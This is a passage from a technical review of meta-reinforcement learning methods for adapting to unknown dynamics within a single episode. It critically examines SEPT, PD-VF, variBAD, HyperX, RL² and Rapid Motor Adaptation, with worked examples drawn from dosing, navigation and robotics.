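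The Bayes-optimal policy can do badly in a rare instance even when the prior is exactly right. Chen, Hu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The other gives 1 in one instance and less than 0.25 in all the others. With 405 equally likely instances and episodes of 100 steps, trying the second action once loses at least 0.25 in each of the 404 ordinary instances, at least 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the rare one. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore never tries it, and in the rare instance it gets half the return of the oracle. If each instance were a patient, the rare patient might object to this policy even though it gives the best average return.

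Their theorem for continuous families has the same weakness. The main term in its bound on the shortfall is inversely proportional to the prior probability of instances close to the real one. A wider range of simulated instances is more likely to include the real one, but it also spreads the prior more thinly.

A designer who distrusts the prior could instead choose the policy that minimises its largest shortfall from the oracle across all instances. In the 405-instance example, this favours trying the second action once, which loses less than 0.5 in any ordinary instance and avoids a loss of 50 in the rare one. In the dosing problem with a fatal first dose, it still favours the safe drug. Because the choice no longer depends on how common each instance is, a far-fetched instance has as much influence as a common one. The designer also still has to say which instances are possible.

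Leaving an instance out of the prior is the most serious error, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose a third type of patient is harmed by both drugs, and each response is equally likely to suggest type A or type B. The best course is to give neither drug, but a program that considers only types A and B keeps treating and scores $-10$. After every odd-numbered dose, at least one more response favours one type than the other, so the program assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent to a type that the patient doesn't have.

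## Probing first, then acting on an estimate of the dynamics

The Bayes-optimal policy trades off information against reward in every action, but for most families nobody can compute it. A simpler design divides the episode in two. In the first few steps, the program probes by taking actions chosen to reveal the dynamics. It then estimates the dynamics from what it observed and passes the estimate to a universal policy, which controls the rest of the episode. As in the dosing problem with a separate test, each probing step replaces one that could have earned reward, so the design is worthwhile only if a short probe reveals enough about the dynamics.

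### Fitting a model and training a policy on the spot

An early method used a whole episode as its probe. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, started from the model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, which predicts the next state with a weighted sum of shared functions. That model required every training instance to go through the same states and actions, which is impossible with patients. Killian and colleagues replaced the sum with a Bayesian neural network that takes the state, the action and a vector $w$ of five numbers as input:

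$$s' \approx f(s, a, w) + \text{noise}.$$

The network can learn from records as they come, and the effect of $w$ can depend on the state.

On a new instance, the program draws $w$ at random and runs one exploratory episode. It adjusts $w$ by gradient descent until the network's predictions match the observed transitions, then adjusts the network's weights too. Finally, it simulates 500 episodes with the fitted network and trains a new policy on them. In 2D navigation, Acrobot and the simulated HIV problem, this produced a near-optimal policy after one real episode. A program that learned directly from its own transitions had made no progress on the navigation task after ten episodes.

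This evaluation does not count the exploratory episode, so the result does not meet the single-episode constraint. An episode of the HIV problem has 200 steps of five days each, so a patient would spend 1,000 days in the exploratory phase before the policy was ready.

Killian and colleagues suggested using $w$ to learn a policy directly, and Yao and colleagues did something close to this in 2018 with Direct Policy Transfer. According to Yang and colleagues, the method trains a separate optimal policy for each training instance, then trains one universal policy to imitate them all. On a new instance it adjusts only $w$, so it doesn't need to train a policy during the test.

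Yang and colleagues see three problems with this. Training one policy per instance takes a lot of computation when there are many instances. A policy that only imitates those policies may fail in states, or with estimates, that they never encountered. Finally, the program has to act on a placeholder value of $w$ at first, and the resulting actions may not reveal the dynamics. For example, if the placeholder makes a car drive gently, the drive would reveal little about the car's grip in a hard turn.

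### Learning which actions to try first

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained a separate policy to act for the first ten steps. An encoder turns the states and actions observed during those steps, $\tau$, into a short vector $\psi(\tau)$. A second policy then performs the task with the state and this vector as input.

To reward the probe, they trained two networks to predict the same recorded transitions. One sees only the state and action, while the other also sees $\psi(\tau)$. The probe earns the reduction in squared error:

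$$R(\tau) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{without}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{with}}(\tau).$$

(The paper prints the difference with its terms reversed, but its text makes clear that a more useful probe should receive a higher reward.) To collect suitable transitions, the researchers put different instances in the same state and applied the same action, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with patients. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the dynamics.

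The test problems were Hopper, a one-legged robot with eight varying masses, joint dampings and friction values, and Striker, a robot arm that hits an object towards a target. On Hopper the method scored 1,303, against 1,025 for an average policy and 1,474 for an oracle. On Striker the object stopped 16 centimetres from the target, against 30 for the average policy and 13 for the oracle.

Estimating the physical parameters explicitly worked less well, scoring 1,033 on Hopper. The mean squared error of the estimates rose from about $10^{-5}$ with two varying parameters to $10^{-2}$ with eight. Zhou and colleagues also tried rewarding the probe with the return that the second policy then earned. This reward is closer to what a designer cares about, but the method scored only 1,057. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of assigning credit, because the second policy can do well after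 a useless probe.

The main results do not meet the single-episode constraint, because the simulator returned the robot to its starting state after the probe. Without that reset, the Hopper score fell to 1,193. A simpler policy that took the ten most recent states and actions as extra input scored 1,143, and the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for Striker without the reset, but they report that the method matched the average policy and did better than the other baselines. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that, within a single episode, a separate probe is better than a short history of states and actions.

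### How SEPT trains and runs

SEPT, the method of Yang and colleagues, also learns a probe, but it counts the probing steps as part of the scored episode. It has a probe policy, an encoder, a decoder and a control policy, all of which are neural networks. A training episode goes as follows:

1. The probe policy acts for $T_p$ steps on a training instance, and the program stores the resulting short trajectory $\tau$.
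2. The probe policy receives a reward for how well the encoder and decoder account for $\tau$, and updates its weights.
3. The encoder and decoder train on a batch of stored probe trajectories.
4. The encoder turns $\tau$ into a dynamics estimate $\hat z$.
5. The control policy $\pi(a \mid s, \hat z)$ acts for the rest of the episode and learns from the task's rewards.

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data into a short vector and reconstruct the data from it. The encoder reads $\tau$ and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$. The decoder takes a vector $z$ and gives the probability $p(\tau \mid z)$ of each trajectory. Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(\tau)$, the log probability of the observed trajectory under the model, but computing this requires averaging over every possible $z$. Training instead maximises a lower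 bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \;\le\; \log p(\tau).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the trajectory from $z$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output is from a fixed standard normal distribution $p(z)$. It penalizes the information stored in $z$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Yang and colleagues used $\beta = 1$, which makes the bound lower than $\log p(\tau)$ by the divergence between $q(z \mid \tau)$ and the exact posterior, so the two sides would be equal if the encoder matched that posterior exactly.

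They also penalise the entropy of $q(z \mid \tau)$, which pushes the encoder towards narrow distributions and makes its variance a less reliable measure of the uncertainty about $z$. The control policy receives only the vector $\hat z$, not the variance, but it trains on the encoder's estimates, including the bad ones. If two instances often produce the same $\hat z$, the policy learns the action that works best on average across both.

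On a new instance, the program runs the probe policy for $T_p$ steps, computes $\hat z$ with the encoder, and runs the control policy with that $\hat z$ until the episode ends. It no longer needs the decoder. The probes lasted 2 steps in 2D navigation, 5 in Acrobot and 8 in the HIV problem (40 days of treatment), at most about 4 per cent of the maximum episode length in each.

### Why the probe seeks predictable trajectories

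The probe's reward is the bound $\mathcal{L}(\tau)$, so it earns most for trajectories that the autoencoder explains well. This may seem backwards, since exploration methods usually reward variety. Yang and colleagues justify the choice with the entropy $H$ of the probe's trajectories, a measure of how varied they are. If $p_\varphi(\tau)$ is the distribution of trajectories that a probe with weights $\varphi$ produces, then

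$$\nabla_\varphi H = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\varphi(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\varphi \log \pi_\varphi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Moving the weights against this gradient is ordinary reinforcement learning with $\log p_\varphi(\tau)$ as the reward, and the bound substitutes for that quantity. The probe therefore learns to produce less varied trajectories. A probe rewarded for variety would keep giving the autoencoder trajectories it could not model.

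The argument is incomplete, because the entropy has two parts:

$$H(\tau) = I(\tau; z) + H(\tau \mid z).$$

The mutual information $I(\tau; z)$ is how much a trajectory reveals about the instance. $H(\tau \mid z)$ is the variation among trajectories from the same instance, due to noise, different starting states and the probe's own random choices. Reducing either one has the same effect on the reward, even though reducing $H(\tau \mid z)$ makes instances easier to tell apart and reducing $I(\tau; z)$ defeats the purpose of the probe.

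Suppose a probe can either wait, which leaves the state unchanged in every instance, or push, which moves the program right in half of the instances and left in the other half. Waiting always produces the same trajectory, so its log probability is 0. Pushing produces one of two equally likely trajectories, each with a log probability of $\log \tfrac12 \approx -0.69$. The probe therefore gets a higher reward for waiting, even though waiting gives no information about which way a push moves the program.

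Yang and colleagues recognize that a probe might learn to stay still, but argue that any randomness in the environment prevents this because trajectories from different instances will still differ. Their argument holds if waiting itself reveals the instance, as when wind blows a motionless robot in a different direction in each one. Randomness with the same distribution in every instance doesn't help. If a noisy sensor adds one of four equally likely readings, waiting scores $-1.39$ and pushing $-2.08$, so waiting still scores 0.69 higher.

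The reward used by Zhou and colleagues does not have this flaw. Without a probe, the best guess for the effect of a push is no movement, which gives a squared error of 1. Probing with a push reduces the error to 0 and receives a reward of 1, while waiting receives no reward. The weakness of their reward is instead that it also rewards information that doesn't affect the best action.

The experiments fit this analysis fairly well. Yang and colleagues tried two other probe rewards: the negative of the bound, which encourages variety, and the total change in the state, which encourages movement. In 2D navigation and the HIV problem, the original reward did better than either alternative. In Acrobot, switching to the variety reward made no clear difference, and the movement reward did slightly better than the original.

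In 2D navigation, the program can't choose to wait, and a move in any direction shows whether the controls are reversed, so making the probe more consistent loses no information. In Acrobot, the program can choose to apply no torque while the pendulum hangs almost still, which reveals little about the pendulum's masses and lengths. A reward for movement should therefore help in Acrobot, but the improvement was small and may have been due to chance.

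### Results in 2D navigation

Yang and colleagues trained each method 20 times on each problem and tested every trained program on 10 instances of 2D navigation and 5 each of Acrobot and HIV. They used fewer runs for the Bayesian network on HIV because it was slow. The table shows the average results, with an unsolved episode counted as 50 steps in 2D navigation and 200 in Acrobot.

| Method | 2D navigation, steps | Acrobot, steps | Acrobot, total reward |
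|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle policy | 12 | 88 | −17.1 |
| SEPT | 20 | 100 | −23.1 |
| Bayesian network | 34 | 169 | −50.6 |
| MAML | 49 | 99 | −20.1 |
| EPOpt-adv | 49 | 91 | −17.5 |
| Average policy | 49 | 114 | −22.2 |

EPOpt-adv, the adversarial part of EPOpt, trains one policy on the 10 per cent of episodes with the lowest returns. That policy sees only the current state. The Bayesian network is the method of Killian and colleagues, changed here so that it had to retrain during the scored episode. This partly explains its low scores, since the episode now includes all the steps it takes with a half-trained policy.

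In 2D navigation, a hidden parameter with two possible values determines which side of the goal a wall blocks, whether the controls are reversed and which way the wind blows. The average policy and EPOpt-adv almost never reached the goal, whereas SEPT reached it in 20 steps on average. This is good evidence that a program should identify which instance it is in if the best action reverses from one instance to another.

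The probe accounts for at most four steps of the eight-step gap between SEPT and the oracle, because even if both probing steps led directly away from the goal, getting back would take only two more. Occasional failures could explain the rest. For example, if solved episodes took 16 steps, a failure rate of about 12 per cent would bring the average to 20.

The test doesn't show that SEPT can handle dynamics it wasn't trained on. This problem has only two sets of dynamics, and Yang and colleagues list two unique training instances, so SEPT had apparently trained on both. At test time it had to recognise one of them from a new starting position. One move is enough to tell them apart, so a policy with a short memory might do as well as SEPT, but the comparison did not include such a policy.

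### Results in Acrobot

The Acrobot experiment does test new dynamics, but only narrowly. The hidden parameters are the masses and lengths of the pendulum's two links, all normally equal to 1. The experiment added the same number to all four, so the instances differed along a single dimension. The training offsets were −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The test offsets were −0.2 and 0.2, which lie between training values, and −0.35 and 0.35, which lie just outside the training range.

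SEPT solved these instances in 100 steps on average, significantly faster than the average policy. MAML took 99 and EPOpt-adv took 91, only three more than the oracle. EPOpt-adv has no information about the instance, so knowing the masses and lengths can't help a policy much here if it has trained on the hard cases. Acrobot is therefore a poor test of how much SEPT gains from estimating the dynamics.

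SEPT's total reward was no better than the average policy's, at −23.1 (standard error 3.1) against −22.2 (standard error 2.3). The probe may explain why SEPT finished sooner but didn't get a higher reward. In Killian and colleagues' version of Acrobot, the penalty at each step grows with the distance of the pendulum's tip below the target height. At the standard lengths, the penalty is 0.45 when the pendulum hangs straight down. Five probing steps that add nothing to the swing would therefore reduce the total reward by about 2.3 points, which is most of the difference between SEPT and MAML.

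Yang and colleagues also compare SEPT with the published results of Direct Policy Transfer, which scored −27.7 on Acrobot and took at least ten steps longer than SEPT in 2D navigation. They didn't run the two methods side by side, so differences in the test instances or the amount of training could account for some of the gap.

### Results on simulated HIV treatment

In the HIV problem, the program reads six blood measurements every five days and prescribes one, both or neither of two drugs. SEPT earned significantly more reward than every other method, while MAML and the Bayesian network earned orders of magnitude less. SEPT also beat the oracle, which it did not do in the other two problems.

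The oracle was given the true parameters but did not clearly outperform the average policy, so SEPT's advantage may not come from information about the dynamics.

One possible explanation is that five unique training patients were too few for the oracle to learn the effects of 12 parameters, whereas SEPT's encoder only had to produce six numbers that differed usefully between patients. Alternatively, the treatment the probe chose for the first 40 days may have been good for every patient, or $\hat z$ may have given the control policy information about the patient's early condition that had little to do with fixed parameters.

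The researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the control policy an estimate computed from a different patient's probe. If the return stayed the same, the policy's advantage could not come from an estimate of the individual patient's dynamics.

### Probe length, ablations and computing cost

Yang and colleagues tested whether a separate probe was necessary by removing it and computing $\hat z$ from the control policy's first steps. The results were much worse on 2D navigation, significantly worse on HIV and about the same on Acrobot.

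Without a probe, the control policy still needs a value of $\hat z$ at the start, and the experiment used the average of all the estimates from training. In 2D navigation, that average falls between the estimates for the two instances and describes neither. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from avoiding this misleading input rather than from providing better evidence.

With several other probe lengths and sizes of $\hat z$, SEPT still beat the competing methods in 2D navigation and HIV and stayed within the margin of error in Acrobot. A longer probe leaves fewer steps for control and gives the autoencoder more to reconstruct. DynaSEPT, a variant that decides at every step how much to probe, did worse than SEPT on all three problems with fixed dynamics.

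SEPT's extra computation is mostly in training, which took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the average policy. On Acrobot, SEPT took 38 minutes to train and 0.12 seconds to run a test episode, while the Bayesian network took about 25 hours and about 2,800 seconds.

### Choosing a policy by its predicted return

In *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) also estimate the dynamics from the first few steps. Their method, PD-VF, learns to predict the return that any of a range of policies would earn on a given instance. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, rather than training a universal policy to maximise return.

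Training has three stages. The first uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train several policies on each training instance. For three of the four test problems, this produced five policies on each of 15 instances, or 75 per problem, each trained for 3 million steps. Every policy then runs on every training instance, so the data include runs in which a policy does badly because it was trained on different dynamics.

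The second stage trains two encoders, each with its own decoder. The dynamics encoder turns a few transitions into a vector $z_d$, and its decoder learns to predict the next state from $z_d$, the current state and the action. The policy encoder turns a longer record of states and actions into a vector $z_\pi$, and its decoder learns to predict the action in each state from $z_\pi$ and that state. The policy decoder can later turn any $z_\pi$ into behaviour.

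In the third stage, a network learns to predict the return from the starting state $s_0$ and the two vectors:

$$\hat G = z_\pi^\top A(s_0, z_d)\, z_\pi, \qquad A = LL^\top .$$

The network outputs the triangular matrix $L$. Because the prediction is quadratic in $z_\pi$ and every $z_\pi$ has length 1, the program can compute the best policy exactly instead of searching for it. The prediction is largest when $z_\pi$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the predicted return.

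For example, suppose policies have two-number descriptions and the first few steps lead to

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The policy $(1, 0)$ has a predicted return of 5, and the policy $(0, 1)$ has a predicted return of 2. The eigenvalues of $A$ are 6 and 1, and the eigenvector for 6 is $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. PD-VF would choose the policy $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, because its predicted return of 6 is higher than that of the other two. PD-VF can therefore select a policy that no training run produced.

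A prediction for such a policy may be wrong, and choosing the policy with the highest prediction tends to favor overestimates. Raileanu and colleagues therefore run the chosen policies on the training instances, add the true returns to the data and retrain the network, up to 20 times. They also retrain the policy decoder on the states that these policies reach. Leaving out either correction gave worse results overall.

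The quadratic form gives $z_\pi$ and $-z_\pi$ the same predicted return, although the decoder may turn them into quite different behaviour, and the eigenvector calculation doesn't determine which of the two to use. It also can't predict a negative return, although many recorded returns in two of the test problems are negative. This second limitation matters less for finding a good policy than for ranking bad ones.

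### How well PD-VF works

The four test problems were a charged spaceship deflected by electric fields (Spaceship), a swimming robot in a current (Swimmer), a four-legged robot in wind (Ant-wind) and the same robot with legs of different lengths (Ant-legs). In the first three, an angle determines the dynamics, and Raileanu and colleagues held out a quarter of the circle for testing. PD-VF probed the dynamics by running one of the trained policies, rather than a policy learned for probing, for one step in Spaceship and Swimmer, two in Ant-wind and four in Ant-legs. It then estimated $z_d$ and chose a policy for the rest of the episode.

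PD-VF earned the highest return of the adaptation methods on most test instances, ahead of MAML, the recurrent method RL², an average policy and a universal policy that received $z_d$. On some instances it came close to policies trained directly on the test instance. Its returns on the training instances were similar to those of the other methods, so its advantage was on dynamics outside the training set.

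The universal policy is the closest comparison here with SEPT. Raileanu and colleagues describe it as a close implementation of SEPT's approach and say they could not match it exactly because the code was unavailable. It used their encoder and opening steps, without a trained probe. The result suggests that choosing from a learned range of policies can generalise better than training one universal policy, but it doesn't show that PD-VF would beat SEPT itself.

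Swimmer is a poor test of adaptation. The paper's tables list the returns of 20 policies, each trained on one current, in all 20 currents. One policy had the highest return in 18 of them. In each of the five test currents, it beat the policy trained on that current, in one case by 210.7 to 136.9. A program could therefore do well by always using this policy, without identifying the current.

This matters for the comparison because PD-VF can draw on 75 training runs. If some runs produce better policies than others, PD-VF can learn to favor those policies even when its dynamics estimate is useless. An average policy or a universal policy from a single run can't benefit in this way. A fairer baseline would be whichever of the 75 policies has the highest average return on the training instances.

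Ant-wind is a better test because the best policy depends on the wind. Of the policies in the tables trained on the 15 training winds, the one that scored highest in the first test wind got 654 there but only 393 in the fourth. Another got 813 in the fourth and 248 in the first. Choosing correctly between them requires information about the wind, so PD-VF's lead on this problem is stronger evidence that its estimate is useful. But PD-VF chooses only once, so if its estimate from the first two steps is wrong, it keeps the wrong policy until the episode ends.

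## Updating the estimate throughout the episode

A program can revise its estimate of the dynamics after every transition while it works on the task, rather than relying on one early estimate. It needs no separate probe, because the actions it takes for the task also supply evidence. The network weights stay frozen, as they do in SEPT, and the policy adapts through an extra input, which can be a belief, a memory or a record of recent transitions.

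There are two main ways to train such a policy. One is to maximise its return over the whole episode, including the part in which it doesn't yet know the dynamics. The other is to train an oracle policy that is given the dynamics in a simulator, then train a network without that information to imitate it. Imitation has worked well on real robots, but a policy that only copies an oracle can't learn to explore, because the oracle never needs to.

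### Learning to update a belief

The Bayes-optimal policy needs an exact belief and an exact plan, and both are usually out of reach. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, learns an approximation to each. Its encoder is a recurrent network that reads the newest state, action and reward after every step and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid \tau_{:t})$, where $\tau_{:t}$ is the trajectory up to step $t$ and $z$ is a short learned description of the instance. A decoder takes a sample of $z$ with a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward. For each step $t$, training maximises

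$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H}\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big),$$

where $\tau_{:H}$ is the complete trajectory.

This resembles SEPT's objective, but SEPT's decoder only has to reproduce the probe that its encoder has read. VariBAD's decoder also has to predict the steps after $t$, which is possible because training happens after the episode ends. In the corridor with possibly reversed controls, storing "played right, landed on square 1" would be enough to reproduce the past. Predicting the rest of the episode requires inferring that the controls are normal, because that determines the result of every later move.

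The divergence term penalizes any difference between the new belief and the previous one, so changing the belief is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions. An uninformative transition should therefore leave the belief almost unchanged, as it would under Bayes' rule.

The policy receives the current state and the mean and variance of the belief. PEARL acts on a single sample from its belief, and SEPT acts on a single vector, so neither gives the policy a direct measure of uncertainty. Suppose that half of the robots in a family are light and half are heavy. Before the first step, the mean of the belief may fall halfway between them. A policy that receives only the mean would then act as if the robot were known to have a medium weight. If it also receives the variance, it can learn to move cautiously when the weight is uncertain and normally when the weight is known to be medium.

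Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the return it earns while the belief is still changing, so the policy can learn to give up some reward for information. In their experiments, Zintgraf and colleagues didn't let the reinforcement-learning updates change the encoder, which made training faster and kept the two objectives from interfering with each other. On a new instance, the program runs only the encoder and the policy.

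### VariBAD's first episode

Zintgraf and colleagues compared variBAD with the Bayes-optimal policy in the small grid with a hidden goal. The agent gets a reward of −0.1 for each step away from the goal and 1 for each step on it. VariBAD learned to search squares it hadn't yet visited. Its decoder predicted no reward on the squares it had checked, and the variance of the belief fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal. Its average return closely followed the Bayes-optimal policy's. From the third episode onwards, variBAD matched a policy that knew where the goal was, while the Bayes-optimal policy did so from the second.

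Training maximised the return over several episodes instead of one. (The paper says four episodes of 15 steps but gives a total of 45 steps, which is three episodes.) This probably matters little here, because finding the goal quickly helps in the first episode too. In a problem where exploration sacrifices a lot of reward, a policy trained this way could explore too much for a single episode.

The tests on simulated robots were harder and had no Bayes-optimal policy for comparison. In the first episode, variBAD and the recurrent method RL² came close to an oracle. PEARL and two descendants of MAML did poorly in that episode, and PEARL performed well only from the third episode on. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that none of these three methods aims for a high return in a single episode, so the comparison mostly shows that the training objective matters.

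The four robot tasks are weaker evidence about unfamiliar dynamics because only one of them, a walking robot with randomised physical parameters, changed the dynamics. In the other three, only the reward varied, depending on whether the robot had to run forwards, backwards or at a certain speed. The encoder also received the rewards as input, which it needed for those three tasks.

VariBAD may also fail on a new instance outside its training family. The encoder may update the belief wrongly, and the policy may respond badly to a belief that didn't occur in training. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that large errors in the decoder's predictions could be a sign of this, although variBAD doesn't run its decoder on new instances.

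### When training rewards are sparse

A policy can learn to explore a new instance only if exploration leads to more reward at some point in training. When rewards are rare, this may never happen. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a treasure hidden in tall grass beside a mountain. The policy can search the grass, or it can climb the mountain, see the treasure and walk straight to it.

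Suppose searching takes 30 steps on average, while climbing takes 10 and the direct walk another 10. Climbing first saves 10 steps. But early in training, the program hasn't learned to use the view from the top, so it climbs for 10 steps and then still searches for 30. Climbing seems to waste 10 steps, and if the program stops climbing, it never learns to use the view.

Their method, HyperX, adds two bonuses to variBAD's rewards during training. The first encourages the program to reach new combinations of state $s$ and belief $b$:

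$$r_{\text{new}} = \| f(s,b) - g(s,b) \|^2 .$$

Here $g$ is a network with fixed random weights, and $f$ learns to copy $g$ on the combinations the program has already encountered. $f$ copies $g$ poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so the bonus is high there. Because the belief is part of the input, standing on the mountain after seeing the treasure to the west is a different input from standing there after seeing it to the east.

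This bonus helps little early in training, when the beliefs are still meaningless. The second bonus therefore rewards the program for visiting states where variBAD's decoder predicts badly, to collect the data the encoder and decoder need. The researchers gradually reduce both bonuses so the final policy explores only as far as the real reward justifies.

In the treasure problem, existing methods often missed the mountain strategy. The paper reports that HyperX learned approximately Bayes-optimal behaviour in tasks where other methods failed or learned a worse strategy. The bonuses fit the single-episode constraint because they apply only in training, but they require a simulator in which the program can try harmful actions freely. The second bonus may also draw the program to pure noise, because a transition that is random in every instance remains hard to predict however much data the decoder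 gets. Reducing the bonus eventually stops this, but the program has already wasted training time on the noise.

### Adaptation in memory

RL², named after the 2016 paper *RL$^2$*, is essentially variBAD without the decoder and its associated objective. A single recurrent network receives the current state, the previous action and the previous reward, combines them with its hidden state (a list of numbers carried from step to step), and chooses the next action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains that training changes the weights slowly, once every few episodes, while fast learning happens through the hidden state, which changes at every step.

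RL² trains its network to maximise return, with no separate objective for forming a belief about the dynamics. If information about how the robot responded to earlier commands raises the return, training favours weights that retain it. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a form for the belief, such as a normal distribution, but the network gets no direct feedback on whether it has inferred the dynamics correctly. VariBAD's decoder gives its encoder such feedback at every step. This may explain why RL² learned more slowly and less reliably than VariBAD in Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, and achieved a lower return on the robot that had to run forwards or backwards.

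Researchers call this kind of adaptation "in-context", a term borrowed from language models, which can learn a new task from examples in their input. Run and Ding use the term only when the recorded interaction contains evidence that changes the policy's later decisions while the weights stay the same, so an input that only describes the task is not enough. RL² meets this definition, and so does a transformer that adapts using a limited window of past transitions, which it processes again at each step. A recurrent network has to select what to keep as each transition arrives, whereas a transformer can use any transition still in its window when it becomes relevant.

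The label doesn't guarantee a good first episode. Algorithm distillation, for instance, trains a network on the recorded learning history of another program, and the network reproduces that program's improvement. If the original program started badly and improved over many episodes, an accurate copy will start badly too.

Run and Ding concentrate on a different weakness, which is that old evidence can mislead if the dynamics change. In the dosing problem, suppose a program estimates a patient's type by majority from the last five responses, each of which indicates the correct type 80 per cent of the time. The program is right 94 per cent of the time while the type is fixed. If the type switches, it is right only 15 per cent of the time after one new response, because the other four come from the old type. A program that uses only the latest response is right 80 per cent of the time in both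 cases. A longer memory is therefore better when the hidden parameter is fixed, but a short one may be safer for a robot that may step onto ice.

Agents built on general-purpose language models can also adapt in context. Run and Ding include them when actions, rewards or tool results change the agent's later decisions, and exclude ordinary one-shot prompting. Whether a test of such an agent meets the single-episode constraint depends on the test's rules for resets and retries, because every restart starts another episode.

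### What a recurrent policy remembers

A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it isn't obvious what the network has stored. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, using several architectures and two quite different training methods. Once a policy had adapted to a task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that it repeated in each episode. Similar behaviours produced loops of similar shape.

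They also nudged the state of the system slightly and measured how fast the disturbed run separated from the original. If $\delta_t$ is the distance between the runs at step $t$, the average of $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$ is negative when the runs converge. It was consistently negative for trained policies and positive for networks with random weights. An average of −0.1, for example, would shrink a disturbance to 37 per cent of its size in ten steps. This stability helps damp noise in the memory, but a memory that damped every disturbance would also fail to register a real change in the dynamics.

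The loops may result largely from the experiment's design. The program repeated the same task over many episodes and kept its memory between them, and the researchers argue that the regular resets push the hidden state into a cycle. A policy with only one episode has no such resets. The study therefore describes memory after adaptation, but does not establish how the memory forms during the first few steps on a new instance.

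### Imitating a policy that knows the dynamics

A simulator's designer knows the hidden parameters, and can use them as the right answers in training. *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) does this with two networks. The first is a universal policy, which reinforcement learning trains with the true parameters as input. The second learns to predict the parameters from the last $h$ states and actions:

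$$\hat z_t = \phi(s_{t-h:t},\, a_{t-h:t-1}).$$

System identification is the estimation of a system's parameters from its behaviour. It usually requires solving a new optimisation problem for each machine. Here the network learns in advance to estimate the parameters from any short trajectory, so on a new machine it can produce a new estimate at every step with little computation.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, changed what the second network predicts. They worked with the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. In their simulator, 17 numbers $e$ describe its situation, including the load it carries, the strength of each motor, the friction of the ground and the local height of the terrain. Training has two phases:

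1. An encoder compresses the 17 numbers into eight, $z = \mu(e)$. A walking policy takes these eight numbers, the robot's state and its previous action as input. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together.
2. An adaptation network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It minimises $\|\hat z - z\|^2$.

The robot runs the walking policy with $\hat z$ in place of $z$, and needs neither rewards nor further training.

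Predicting eight numbers is easier than predicting 17, because different causes can have the same effect. A heavy load and weak motors may both make the legs lag behind their commands, and half a second of walking may not be enough to tell which is responsible. If both require the same correction, the policy doesn't have to distinguish them. Reinforcement learning shapes the eight numbers to preserve differences that affect how the robot should walk.

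The training data in the second phase also has to include bad walking. The researchers therefore ran the policy with the adaptation network's own estimates of $z$, which were random at first, and paired the resulting stumbles with the true $z$. If they had collected data by running the policy with the true $z$, the network would have learned only from a robot that walks well, and its first mistake on a real robot would have led to states it had never seen in training.

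### Rapid Motor Adaptation in simulation and on the robot

The simulated test was stricter than the usual problem, in which the hidden parameter is fixed, because the simulator had a 1 per cent chance of drawing new conditions at each step. At 100 steps per second, conditions changed about once a second on average, while the adaptation network's window covered half a second. Some conditions also lay slightly outside the training range. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes for each.

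| Policy | Success rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, given the true $z$ | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Average policy (domain randomisation) | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Policy using predictions of all the physical parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Walking policy without its adaptation network | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Policy that optimises $z$ from trial runs | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

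Rapid Motor Adaptation closed 80 per cent of the gap between the average policy and the oracle. The policy that relied on explicit parameter predictions succeeded less often than the average policy, which had no information about the conditions. A policy trained with accurate parameters can perform worse when given inaccurate ones than a policy that never had any. The last method's low score is less informative because the method needs 40,000 samples to adapt and the conditions kept changing.

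On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues ran five trials of each indoor task, or only two if a method failed badly. With adaptation, the robot crossed a foam mattress every time and got down a 15-centimetre step in 80 per cent of trials. It carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, twice the largest load in training. Without the adaptation network, it mostly stopped moving forward under loads of more than 8 kilograms, though it rarely fell. Outdoors, it walked through sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure, and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent of attempts. Although its training included no stairs, it walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of attempts.

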